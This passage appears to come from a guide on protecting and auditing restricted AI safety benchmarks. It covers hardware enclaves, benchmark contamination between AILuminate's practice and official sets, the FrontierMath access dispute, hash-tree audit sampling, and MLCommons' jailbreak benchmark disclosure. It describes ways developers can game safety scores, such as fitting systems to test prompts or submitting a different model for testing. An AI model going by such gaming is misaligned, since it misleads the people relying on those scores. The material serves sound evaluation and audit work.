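Grading can also expose prompts. If the group uses another company's hosted model to judge the responses, the group will usually send that company the prompts too. Running the grader on the group's own machine avoids this.

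### A third party that both sides trust

A government testing institute or an independent laboratory could receive the prompts from the steward and the weights from the developer, then run the test on its own machines, so that the developer never sees the prompts and the steward never sees the weights. This works only if the third party holds the weights, because prompts sent through the developer's API still end up on the developer's servers.

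The third party needs security good enough to protect both secrets, since a single break-in could expose them. Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing safeguards from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person's role requires, and supervised rooms for reading documents. They propose these mainly to protect developers, but a steward should ask for its prompts to be protected in the same way.

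The arrangement is more practical for open-weight models. The private non-profit that wrote the same 500 prompts as the university group may have no engineers who can run a model of Beam's size, but a laboratory could run one without needing any developer's agreement.

### One run in a hardware enclave

A hardware enclave replaces much of the trust in a third party with trust in a computer chip. It is different from the group's enclave access level, where specialists read prompts under supervision. In a hardware enclave, the processor encrypts everything in the protected part of its memory, so even the company that owns the machine cannot read it. If the group tested a closed model on its 40 prompts this way, a run would go roughly as follows:

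1. **Agree on the code and the result.** The developer supplies the program that runs its model, and the group supplies the one that asks the questions. They decide what may leave the enclave and who receives it.
2. **Start the enclave.** One side rents a suitable cloud machine and starts it. That side can turn the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. **Prove which code is running.** This step is called attestation. The machine computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads, and the chip signs the hashes with a secret key that its manufacturer vouches for. Each side checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. Each also includes a fresh random number in its request, so that nobody can send back an old report.
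4. **Load the prompts and the model.** The signed report contains a new encryption key, and only this enclave can decrypt what that key locks. The group encrypts its prompts with it, and the developer encrypts its weights.
5. **Run the test.** Each side approves the other's code before anything runs. A side may black out parts of its code if software confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
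6. **Release the agreed result.** For example, the enclave might tell both sides that the model refused 31 of the 40 prompts, and send the full responses only to the group.
7. **Delete everything.** When the enclave shuts down, it destroys its temporary memory key. Any encrypted data left on the machine is then unreadable.

Attestation has to come before loading, because a side that sends its secrets first has no protection if the enclave is running the wrong program. The hashes are useful only if each side knows which program each one identifies. Ideally, the software is open source and anyone who builds it gets an identical file. An outsider can then build it, compute the hash and confirm that the enclave is running the unaltered program.

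### What researchers have tested and what it cost

In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried an early version of this approach with the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. The trial ran GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on five rows of a biology dataset. It showed that the parts could work together, but neither side had a valuable secret to protect.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) measured the overhead on a larger scale, running a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave could use only CPUs, not GPUs.

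| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor with the enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor without it | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU without an enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same processor without one. Schnabl and colleagues also report a cost 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for the processor without the enclave. Based on their prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

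For a small benchmark, the delay is a bigger problem than the price. Suppose the group runs 40 prompts ten times each and every response is 1,000 tokens long. At these rates the enclave would cost about $23 but take two and a half days, compared with about half an hour on the GPU. The compression also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test, from 58.9% for the uncompressed version on the GPU to 51.4% in the enclave. A developer could fairly object that the compressed model is not the one it sells.

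Newer GPUs have enclave features, which remove most of these drawbacks. Google DeepMind (2026) announced the first test of this kind on a proprietary model in August. Trask and colleagues describe how AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on some of AILuminate's reserve prompts, which no model had processed before. Singapore's AI safety institute then tested the same model on its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

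The AILuminate test ran on one Nvidia H100 GPU. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, a figure they take from a 2023 Nvidia post. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. Trask and colleagues report no scores for Gemini, so the pilot is evidence that the procedure works on a commercial model, not that the model is safe.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is one of Google's smaller models. The largest models need many GPUs, and Trask and colleagues name clusters of enclaves as their next step. Until those clusters work, the models with the most worrying capabilities may be the hardest to test this way.

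### What both sides still have to trust

An enclave protects its users only if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer do not work together against them. In the Gemini pilot, Google developed the model, owned the cloud and ran the service that signed and checked the attestation report. AVERI therefore relied partly on Google not to access the prompts. Intel and Nvidia made the protected chips, which gave AVERI some independent assurance, but a steward would be safer using another company's cloud and checking the report independently.

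The two sides could not inspect all of the code either. Rebuilding Gemini's software from open-source parts would have taken too much engineering, so some of Google's private code ran without a full check, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders also cannot reproduce the exact build of the enclave's operating system, because the process uses secret signing keys.

The chips can have flaws, and researchers have found several ways to attack them. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on different manufacturers' hardware, so that a reader can trust the result as long as at least one of the chips is sound. This approach is poorly suited to a hazardous benchmark, because a single flawed chip would be enough to leak the prompts.

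A developer could also submit a cautious version of its model for testing in an enclave and sell a different one, and the score would not reveal the switch. Schnabl and colleagues address this by publishing a hash of the tested model next to its score. When a customer later uses the model in another enclave, the customer's software can check that the hashes match. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes a similar link, in which an open-source server computes the hash of the secret weights it has loaded. Both designs require the developer to serve its customers from enclaves, which is a much bigger commitment than a single test.

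Releasing only a total score would hide grading mistakes. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the outputs themselves, and the university group should also ask for the full responses.

### AILuminate's practice and official sets

AILuminate has more than 24,000 prompts per language. MLCommons, the industry and academic consortium behind it, protects them mainly by keeping half in a private official set. Ghosh and colleagues drew the official set and the practice set at random from the same pool, and each set has 1,000 prompts for each of 12 types of hazard. MLCommons calls the practice set public, but only a tenth of it is free to download, and developers have to request the rest.

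A developer can use the practice test while it adjusts its system. When the system is ready, MLCommons runs the official test, which requires the model to be available from a hosting service or through an API. The developer receives grades but no list of the prompts its system failed. MLCommons also keeps its grading models secret, because a developer could otherwise use them as a filter and get a perfect score without making its model safer.

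Because the two sets come from the same pool, a system should score about the same on both. Suppose it gives unsafe responses to 1% of the practice prompts and 3% of the official ones. With 12,000 prompts in each set, chance would rarely produce a gap larger than about 0.4 percentage points at these rates. Some prompts are variants of one another, which widens that margin, but probably not to 2 points. The most likely explanation is that the developer fitted the system to the practice prompts.

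The gap would not show how that happened. The developer may have trained on the prompts deliberately, or the prompts may have entered its training data by accident. The developer may also have tried many versions of a filter and kept the one with the best practice score, without any training. A gap can also arise innocently if the developer graded the practice test with an open-source model, because the official test uses MLCommons' own graders. The comparison is fair only if both tests use the same graders, system and settings.

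A system may have trained on the test prompts even if the gap between its practice and official scores is small. The official prompts pass through developers' interfaces, so they could leak into training data as well, inflating the system's scores on both sets. The same three suppliers wrote most of the prompts, so training on the practice set might also raise the official score without making the system safer for real users. MLCommons can detect a leak of the official set by adding reserve prompts to it and comparing scores on the old and new prompts.

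Readers outside MLCommons will rarely see a gap between a system's results on the two sets. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid anyone to publish practice results, which stops developers from advertising unofficial scores but also hides a sign of contamination. Grades can hide a gap too. A system is graded "Good" if its rate of unsafe responses is between 0.5 and 1.5 times that of a reference system. If the reference rate is 4%, a system with 2.5% on one set and 5.5% on the other is graded "Good" on both. A steward who wants outsiders to notice contamination should publish both percentages, as Wu and colleagues did for their medical benchmark.

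### Choosing an arrangement

To test a closed model on the 40 most restricted prompts, the group should first ask for a hardware enclave. If the developer refuses or the model is too large for one, the next choice is an API with logging turned off, and the group should plan to replace the prompts it sends. The group should not give the developer a copy of these prompts, because the developer would also hold the rubrics and could run the test as often as it liked before reporting a score.

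The table matches each arrangement to the group's access levels. It leaves out the registered level, which contains model responses and no prompts.

| Arrangement | Suitable prompts | With an open-weight model | With a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer runs a supplied copy | Open, or controlled if the developer has signed the access agreement | Steward can repeat the test on a downloaded model | Steward can repeat the test only with the developer's help |
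| Steward uses the developer's interface | Open, or controlled with a ban on storage; most restricted only as a fallback | Rarely needed, because the steward can run the model itself | The usual choice |
| Trusted third party | Controlled, or most restricted if the group has vetted the staff who will see them | Useful if the steward lacks hardware or engineers | Works only if the developer hands over the weights |
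| Hardware enclave | Most restricted, and any held-out set | Useful on a rented machine, to hide the prompts from its owner | Strongest protection, if the model fits and the developer agrees |

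## Opening a restricted benchmark to independent audit

Suppose the university group tests a closed model through its developer's interface and reports that the model refused 31 of the 40 most restricted prompts. The developer says the score is unfairly low and a rival says it is too generous, but neither can read the prompts. An auditor independent of the group and the developer could settle the dispute. But the auditor could also leak the prompts, so the group wants to share only what each check requires.

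### What an auditor has to check

| Check | Least material needed | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The items measure what the steward claims | The test's stated purpose and a random sample of prompts | Experts may disagree about what counts as dangerous |
| The answer key or rubric is right | The key or rubrics for the same sample | Errors too rare for the sample or too subtle for the auditor |
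| The grader is accurate | A random sample of responses, which people regrade without seeing the original grades | Errors concentrated in one model's responses |
| The reported run took place | Dated logs, the exact model version and the developer's own record of requests | Records that both sides have altered |
| Nobody dropped items or runs afterwards | An item list and test plan fixed before the run, and the full list of grades | Runs that nobody recorded |

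An auditor can judge the items only against a clear claim. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), advises evaluators to explain why they developed a test, which risks it addresses and where its results apply. If the group says its 40 prompts cover biology, chemistry and computer security, and the auditor finds that 35 are about biology, the claim needs correcting even if every prompt is good.

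The developer's records are useful because the group does not control them. If the group ran the test three times and published the most striking result, the developer would have about three times as many requests on file as the group reported. Running an open-weight model on the group's own machine creates no such outside record, so the group should tell someone outside the group, such as the chair of its review panel, before each run.

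### FrontierMath and undisclosed access

An auditor also needs to know who else has seen the test. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps mostly private. The problems are harmless, but a dispute in January 2025 showed that undisclosed access can damage trust in a score.

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it scored about 25% on FrontierMath. The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support, which the four earlier versions had not mentioned. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. They had signed non-disclosure agreements and avoided discussing the problems by email to keep them secret. Within days the business press was covering the dispute,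 including Meyer (2025) in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It also had the solutions, except those for a planned held-out set of 50 problems, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's role. It also needed written permission to share the problems with anyone else, which would let a sponsor block an audit.

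An Epoch employee replied to the LessWrong post that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for openness. OpenAI denied using the data to guide o3's development. Epoch's lead mathematician believed o3's score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it before finishing the held-out set and running its own test. Several commenters pointed out that a ban on training would not stop OpenAI from using the problems to choose between versions of a model.

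Epoch's own testing could not settle the matter, because OpenAI had announced two scores for each model, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. Epoch ran the smaller o3-mini and got 11%. In a comment on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch said it did not know what produced the higher scores, which could have come from more computing power, extra tools or a majority vote over many attempts. An auditor therefore needs to know the settings as well as the questions to repeat a test.

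A steward can avoid most of this by keeping a public register of who paid for the benchmark and who holds the questions and answers, since when and on what terms. The steward should refuse any contract that forbids publishing the register or showing the items to an auditor. Epoch now states on FrontierMath's page that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

FrontierMath also contained many errors, although expert mathematicians had vetted it. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), models show significantly greater mathematical ability on the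 new version, so the faulty problems had probably made them look weaker than they were.

### What a sample of 60 items can show

An auditor can find errors on that scale by checking a small random sample. If 42% of the problems are faulty, a sample of ten will include at least one faulty problem 99.6% of the time. The auditor still has to recognise the fault, which the original reviewers had often failed to do, and a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours.

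A sample without defects also puts an upper limit on the likely defect rate. If a share p of the items is defective, the chance that n random items are all sound is (1 − p)^n. With 5% defective and 60 items in the sample, that chance is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. An auditor who finds no defect in 60 random items can therefore say with 95% confidence that the defect rate is below about 5%.

| Random items checked, all sound | Upper limit on the defect rate (95% confidence) |
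|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

One defect among the 60 sampled items raises the upper confidence limit on the defect rate to 7.7%, and three raise it to 12.4%. The auditor has to decide the sample size and what counts as a defect before drawing the sample. Otherwise a steward who dislikes the result can argue that an ambiguous rubric is not a defect, or ask for another sample.

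These limits assume a large benchmark. In a small one, each item read is a larger share of the total, but the auditor still has to read much of the set. The auditor has to read 43 of the group's 110 controlled prompts to rule out six or more defects among them. Ruling out two or more among the 40 most restricted prompts means reading 31, so the auditor may as well read all 40.

### Proving that the sample is fair

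The calculation fails if the steward picks the sample, because the steward could pick 60 items it knows to be good. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) proposes a method that stops a steward from doing this. For the group's benchmark, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The group publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its complete item list and names a time for the draw.
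2. Servers run by independent organisations record when the fingerprint arrived. They never see the items that stay hidden.
3. At the chosen time, a public service called a randomness beacon issues a number that nobody could have predicted. The paper uses one that issues a number every three seconds.
4. A fixed formula turns the number into 60 positions on the list.
5. The group shows the auditor the items at those positions and proves that each was there from the start.

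The fingerprint has to come before the random number, or the group could move its best items into the chosen positions. The servers' record also makes repeated attempts visible. If 5% of the items are defective, about one draw in 22 contains no defect, so a group that secretly registered 22 differently ordered lists would have about a 65% chance of getting at least one clean sample to show.

The fingerprint comes from a hash tree. A hash is a short code that identifies the exact version of a file or a single prompt. With eight prompts, for example, the group hashes each one together with its position to get eight codes. It then hashes neighbouring codes in pairs to get four, repeats this to get two, and hashes those together to get one. The group publishes only this final code, called the root.

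The group can prove that prompt 3 was on the list without revealing the other seven prompts. It gives the auditor prompt 3 and three codes: the code for prompt 4, the combined code for prompts 1 and 2, and the combined code for prompts 5 to 8. The auditor hashes prompt 3, combines the result with each code in turn, and checks that the final result matches the published root.

The proof stays short for a large benchmark. *PrivaDE* (2025) gives the number of codes as the base-2 logarithm of the number of items, rounded up, so a list of 500 needs nine and BioTIER's 542 prompts need ten. The root is binding, which *VeriSBOM* (2026) defines to mean that nobody can change the underlying data later without detection. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) uses the same construction to let an inspector check selected entries about a country's warheads without learning the rest.

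For a hazardous benchmark, the group should also add a long random number to each item before hashing it, and reveal that number only when it reveals the item. Otherwise, someone who guesses the exact wording of a prompt can confirm it by hashing the guess and checking whether it matches a code. Multiple-choice answers are even easier to guess, since there may be only four possibilities.

The auditor can use the root to confirm that an item was on the list, but not that the item is any good or that the group used it. After the test, the group can build another tree from the responses and grades in the same order, and the auditor can open the same 60 positions in both. If the group had left 20 of the 500 prompts out of its results, the 60 positions would include at least one of them about 93% of the time. The auditor should also receive the list of all 500 grades, which contains no hazardous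 text and is enough to recalculate the overall score.

### What the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark discloses

MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark has a detailed disclosure policy that covers each part of the test separately. Maple and colleagues treated every publication decision as irreversible and judged each part by its worst realistic harm. They divided the evidence as follows:

| Part of the benchmark | Published | Kept for authorised auditors and researchers |
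|---|---|---|
| Attacks | The categories of attack | The specific attacks, transformed prompts and code |
| Grader | Its stages, scoring rubric, rules and error rates | The models it uses, their instructions and thresholds |
| Results for each model | An overall grade and the change in safe responses under attack | Results by type of hazard or attack |
| Results for all eight models together | Rates by type of hazard and attack | Every prompt, response, human label and score |

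Maple and colleagues do not publish which model is worst at refusing requests about topics such as weapons, though most readers would want to know. They adopted a member organisation's suggestion that results this sensitive should appear only with a margin of error, although the current benchmark cannot meet that requirement.

The numbers support their decision. Each hazard has only 24 original prompts. The published 1.56% rate of unsafe responses about violent crime before any attack equals 3 of 192 responses across all eight models. If one model gave 2 unsafe responses out of 24, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 27%. The attacked versions reuse the same 24 prompts, so they add less information than the same number of new prompts would. The grader also makes mistakes, and because it gives only a yes-or-no verdict, Maple and colleagues could not include its uncertainty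 in the margin.

Better statistics will not allow every result to be published. For weapons, Maple and colleagues expect never to publish anything more detailed than results for all models combined. For child sexual exploitation, they expect to publish results for individual models later, because child-safety experts told them that organisations working against such abuse could use these results.

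The published error rates show why an auditor needs the raw evidence. On a sample labelled by humans, the grader missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. On the benchmark itself, it flagged only 18.65% of responses under attack and 11.08% without attack. At the sample's error rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% even if every response were safe. Its false-alarm rate must therefore have been lower on the benchmark, perhaps because the sample contained more difficult cases. Outsiders cannot tell how much lower, but an auditor could find out by regrading a few hundred of the benchmark responses.

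The human labels need checking as well. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40 of the 859 responses and mostly agreed on which were unsafe, but one person labelled all the rest.

Maple and colleagues also report a mistake that outsiders could not have found. One of the tested models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, had helped write the prompts for one of the attacks, which may have made the model look weaker than it is. They calculate that removing the attack would not change the model's grade. Their openness is a good sign, but only someone with the withheld results for that model can confirm the calculation.

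### How independent the reviewer is

Maple and colleagues say that controlled review has so far included a check of the attack implementations by an unnamed member organisation. This was useful quality control, but it was not an independent audit, because the reviewer belongs to MLCommons, the consortium that owns the benchmark. A member with a model in the test, such as a company, would also have an obvious stake in the outcome, though a university without one might have little. The review covered the attacks but not the grader, the run or the scores.

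Neutral reviewers are hard to find in such a small field. One of the benchmark's authors is affiliated with Google DeepMind, and two of the eight tested models are Google's. AVERI, the auditing institute that tested Gemini in a hardware enclave, is one possible reviewer. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, describes its purpose as promoting "rigorous third-party verification" of developers' safety claims, with secure access to non-public information. AVERI would have to keep another of the benchmark's authors out of the audit, because that person lists it as an affiliation. MLCommons could answer many of these doubts by publishing each reviewer's name, interests and findings, and a list of what the reviewer saw.

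The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, has a standard for outside evaluations called AEF-1. Charnock and colleagues describe it as a set of minimum operating conditions. SecureBio, which helped to write it, explains how it applies each part to its own work:

- **Access and resources.** It asks for a version close to the one the public will use and another without safeguards, and its public report says so if the access was inadequate.
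- **Conflicts of interest.** It may accept money to cover the cost of a test, but never money that depends on the result, and it discloses the funding.
- **Control of the analysis.** It chooses the methods and writes its own conclusions. The developer sees the report early and can identify confidential business information.
- **Methods and results.** It reports which tests it ran, with what settings, and which of them it keeps private.
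- **Sensitive information.** It withholds hazardous details, but a developer cannot remove a result because it is unflattering. If SecureBio redacts something, it says whether the redaction materially affects the conclusions.

SecureBio keeps held-out sets and regularly compares how models score on them and on the other items. It does not give firms the solutions to its private tests, and it reports only summary scores so that developers cannot target particular items. It also publishes corrections.

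These rules protect an evaluator from pressure by the developer it is testing, but they do not provide for anyone to check the evaluator. SecureBio wrote BioTIER, runs it on new models and uses its list of dangerous prompts to help decide which findings to withhold. Because the same organisation does all three, a prompt listed by mistake may go unnoticed. A summary score cannot reveal such a mistake, so an auditor would need the individual items and grades that SecureBio rightly keeps from developers.

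### Deciding how widely to report a finding

Evaluators also have to decide how widely to share their findings. The *Issue Brief* on biological safety tests from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposes three tiers of sharing. The proposal reflects preliminary thinking among the forum's member firms.

| Who may see it | What it includes |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, models tested, main results, limitations and a redacted example question |
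| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, known researchers and other developers | Full descriptions of the threat, detailed methods and detailed analysis |
| Only those who need it to act, such as the model's developer | Specific weaknesses in a model, private test sets and specialised training data |

The results can change the tier. Evaluators would normally name the models they tested, unless this would point readers to a model with a serious, exploitable weakness. They could disclose such a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. The brief also reports that some experts want more openness when a test suggests that a model cannot do something dangerous. This is sensible because false reassurance could lead to an unsafe release, and such results usually contain less that someone could misuse.

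The public learns least about the most alarming results, which a developer may also want to hide for commercial reasons. An auditor should therefore see material from all three tiers and judge whether the hazard justified each restriction. The brief allows evaluators to receive private test sets but does not cover auditors who check those evaluators.

BioTIER shows how such a restriction can make a result hard to use or check. Marshall and colleagues had good reason to hide the real name of "CA-1", the theme of dangerous prompts that most models always answered. But a developer without access to BioTIER does not know what to fix, and outside biologists cannot rule out that models answer these prompts because the theme is less dangerous than its label suggests. One or two independent specialists could read the CA-1 prompts and publish a yes-or-no opinion on whether the label is right, without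 naming the theme.

A time limit would help less here than it does with a software flaw. Developers can update closed models to refuse the prompts, but they can't update the copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The theme may have to stay unnamed for as long as a capable downloadable model will answer prompts about it.

### Why one visit is not enough

Even a correct result can go out of date within weeks. Marshall and colleagues tested four leading models in May 2026 and again on 2 July, using the same prompts and grading. The table gives the share of dangerous prompts that each model refused.

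| Model | May 2026 | 2 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Results for three of the four models changed by 12 to 28 percentage points, although the models' names stayed the same, and Gemini rose from last place to second. Gemini's improvement coincided with a change in the role of a filter in Google's interface, which produced none of its refusals in May and almost all of them in July. The models' answers to harmless questions barely changed, so a general test of helpfulness would have missed the shift.

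An auditor who ran GPT-5.5 for the first time in July would have got 52% and might have concluded that the published 67% was wrong. To check the old score, the auditor needs the original responses and logs, or a frozen copy of the model from May. To see whether the score still holds, the auditor must test the current service again. Repeating the test with prompts the developer has already received does not expose any new ones.

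Open-weight models are easier to recheck because a downloaded copy does not change, though a hosted copy can still become unavailable. MLCommons planned to test ten open-weight models but finished only eight because the hosting company changed its service.

### How much access to the model an auditor needs

To test a closed model, auditors need access from its developer as well as the prompts from the steward. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but it doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each of which includes the one before it.

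| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Matching term in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, including versions without safety training and with filters switched off | General description of the training topics, the model's standing instructions and its safeguards | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Further training on the evaluator's own data, and the probabilities behind each word | Detailed methods for the developer's own tests, and the settings used in deployment | "State of the art" |
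| AL3 | Full access to the model's internal workings | Complete internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | "More innovative" |

AL1 is enough to check a refusal score, because an auditor who can switch the filters on and off can see whether the filter or the model refused, which is what changed in Gemini's case. AL2 is more useful for a knowledge test, because further training may bring out knowledge the model did not show in its answers. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had used AL3 methods on a closed model.

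The length of an auditor's access matters as much as its depth. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Outside evaluators often get only a few days, which is enough to rerun a test but may leave no time to investigate a surprising result.

The match with the code's terms is Charnock and colleagues' own reading, and they acknowledge that others may interpret the code differently. They also place some unverified assurances at the lowest level, such as OpenAI's statement to the evaluator METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement is better than no statement, but Maple and colleagues are right that verification should not depend on a developer's word alone.

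### Auditing the 500 prompts

The university group asks two researchers at another institution to audit its benchmark. One specialises in biosecurity and the other in AI evaluation, and they can call in a chemist or a computer-security expert. Neither has worked with the group or for a developer whose model the group tests. A donor pays them a fixed fee, whatever they find.

The group has already published the root of its hash tree, and the randomness beacon selects 60 of the 500 prompts. On average, the sample contains about 42 open prompts, 13 controlled ones and 5 of the most restricted, so the auditors need to see only about 18 unpublished prompts to judge the benchmark as a whole. Five prompts are too few to judge the most restricted part, so the auditors and the experts they call in together read all 40 of its prompts in the supervised room, each in their own field.

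The auditors find one faulty rubric among the 60, which counts ordinary safety advice as dangerous help, so the defect rate is probably below 7.7%. They also regrade the 40 responses behind the disputed score. The group had counted one response as a refusal, but it apologises and then gives the information anyway, so the score falls from 31 to 30. The developer's records show 43 requests, and the group's logs record the extra three as repeats after a lost connection.

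The auditors write their own report. The group can ask them to remove hazardous details but not criticism, and the outside panel settles any disagreement. The auditors state in the published version whether the removals affect the conclusions. The group corrects the rubric, recalculates every score based on it and publishes the changes with the date of the original test. It repeats the test on the same model every three months, and the auditors check one of these repeat tests each year.
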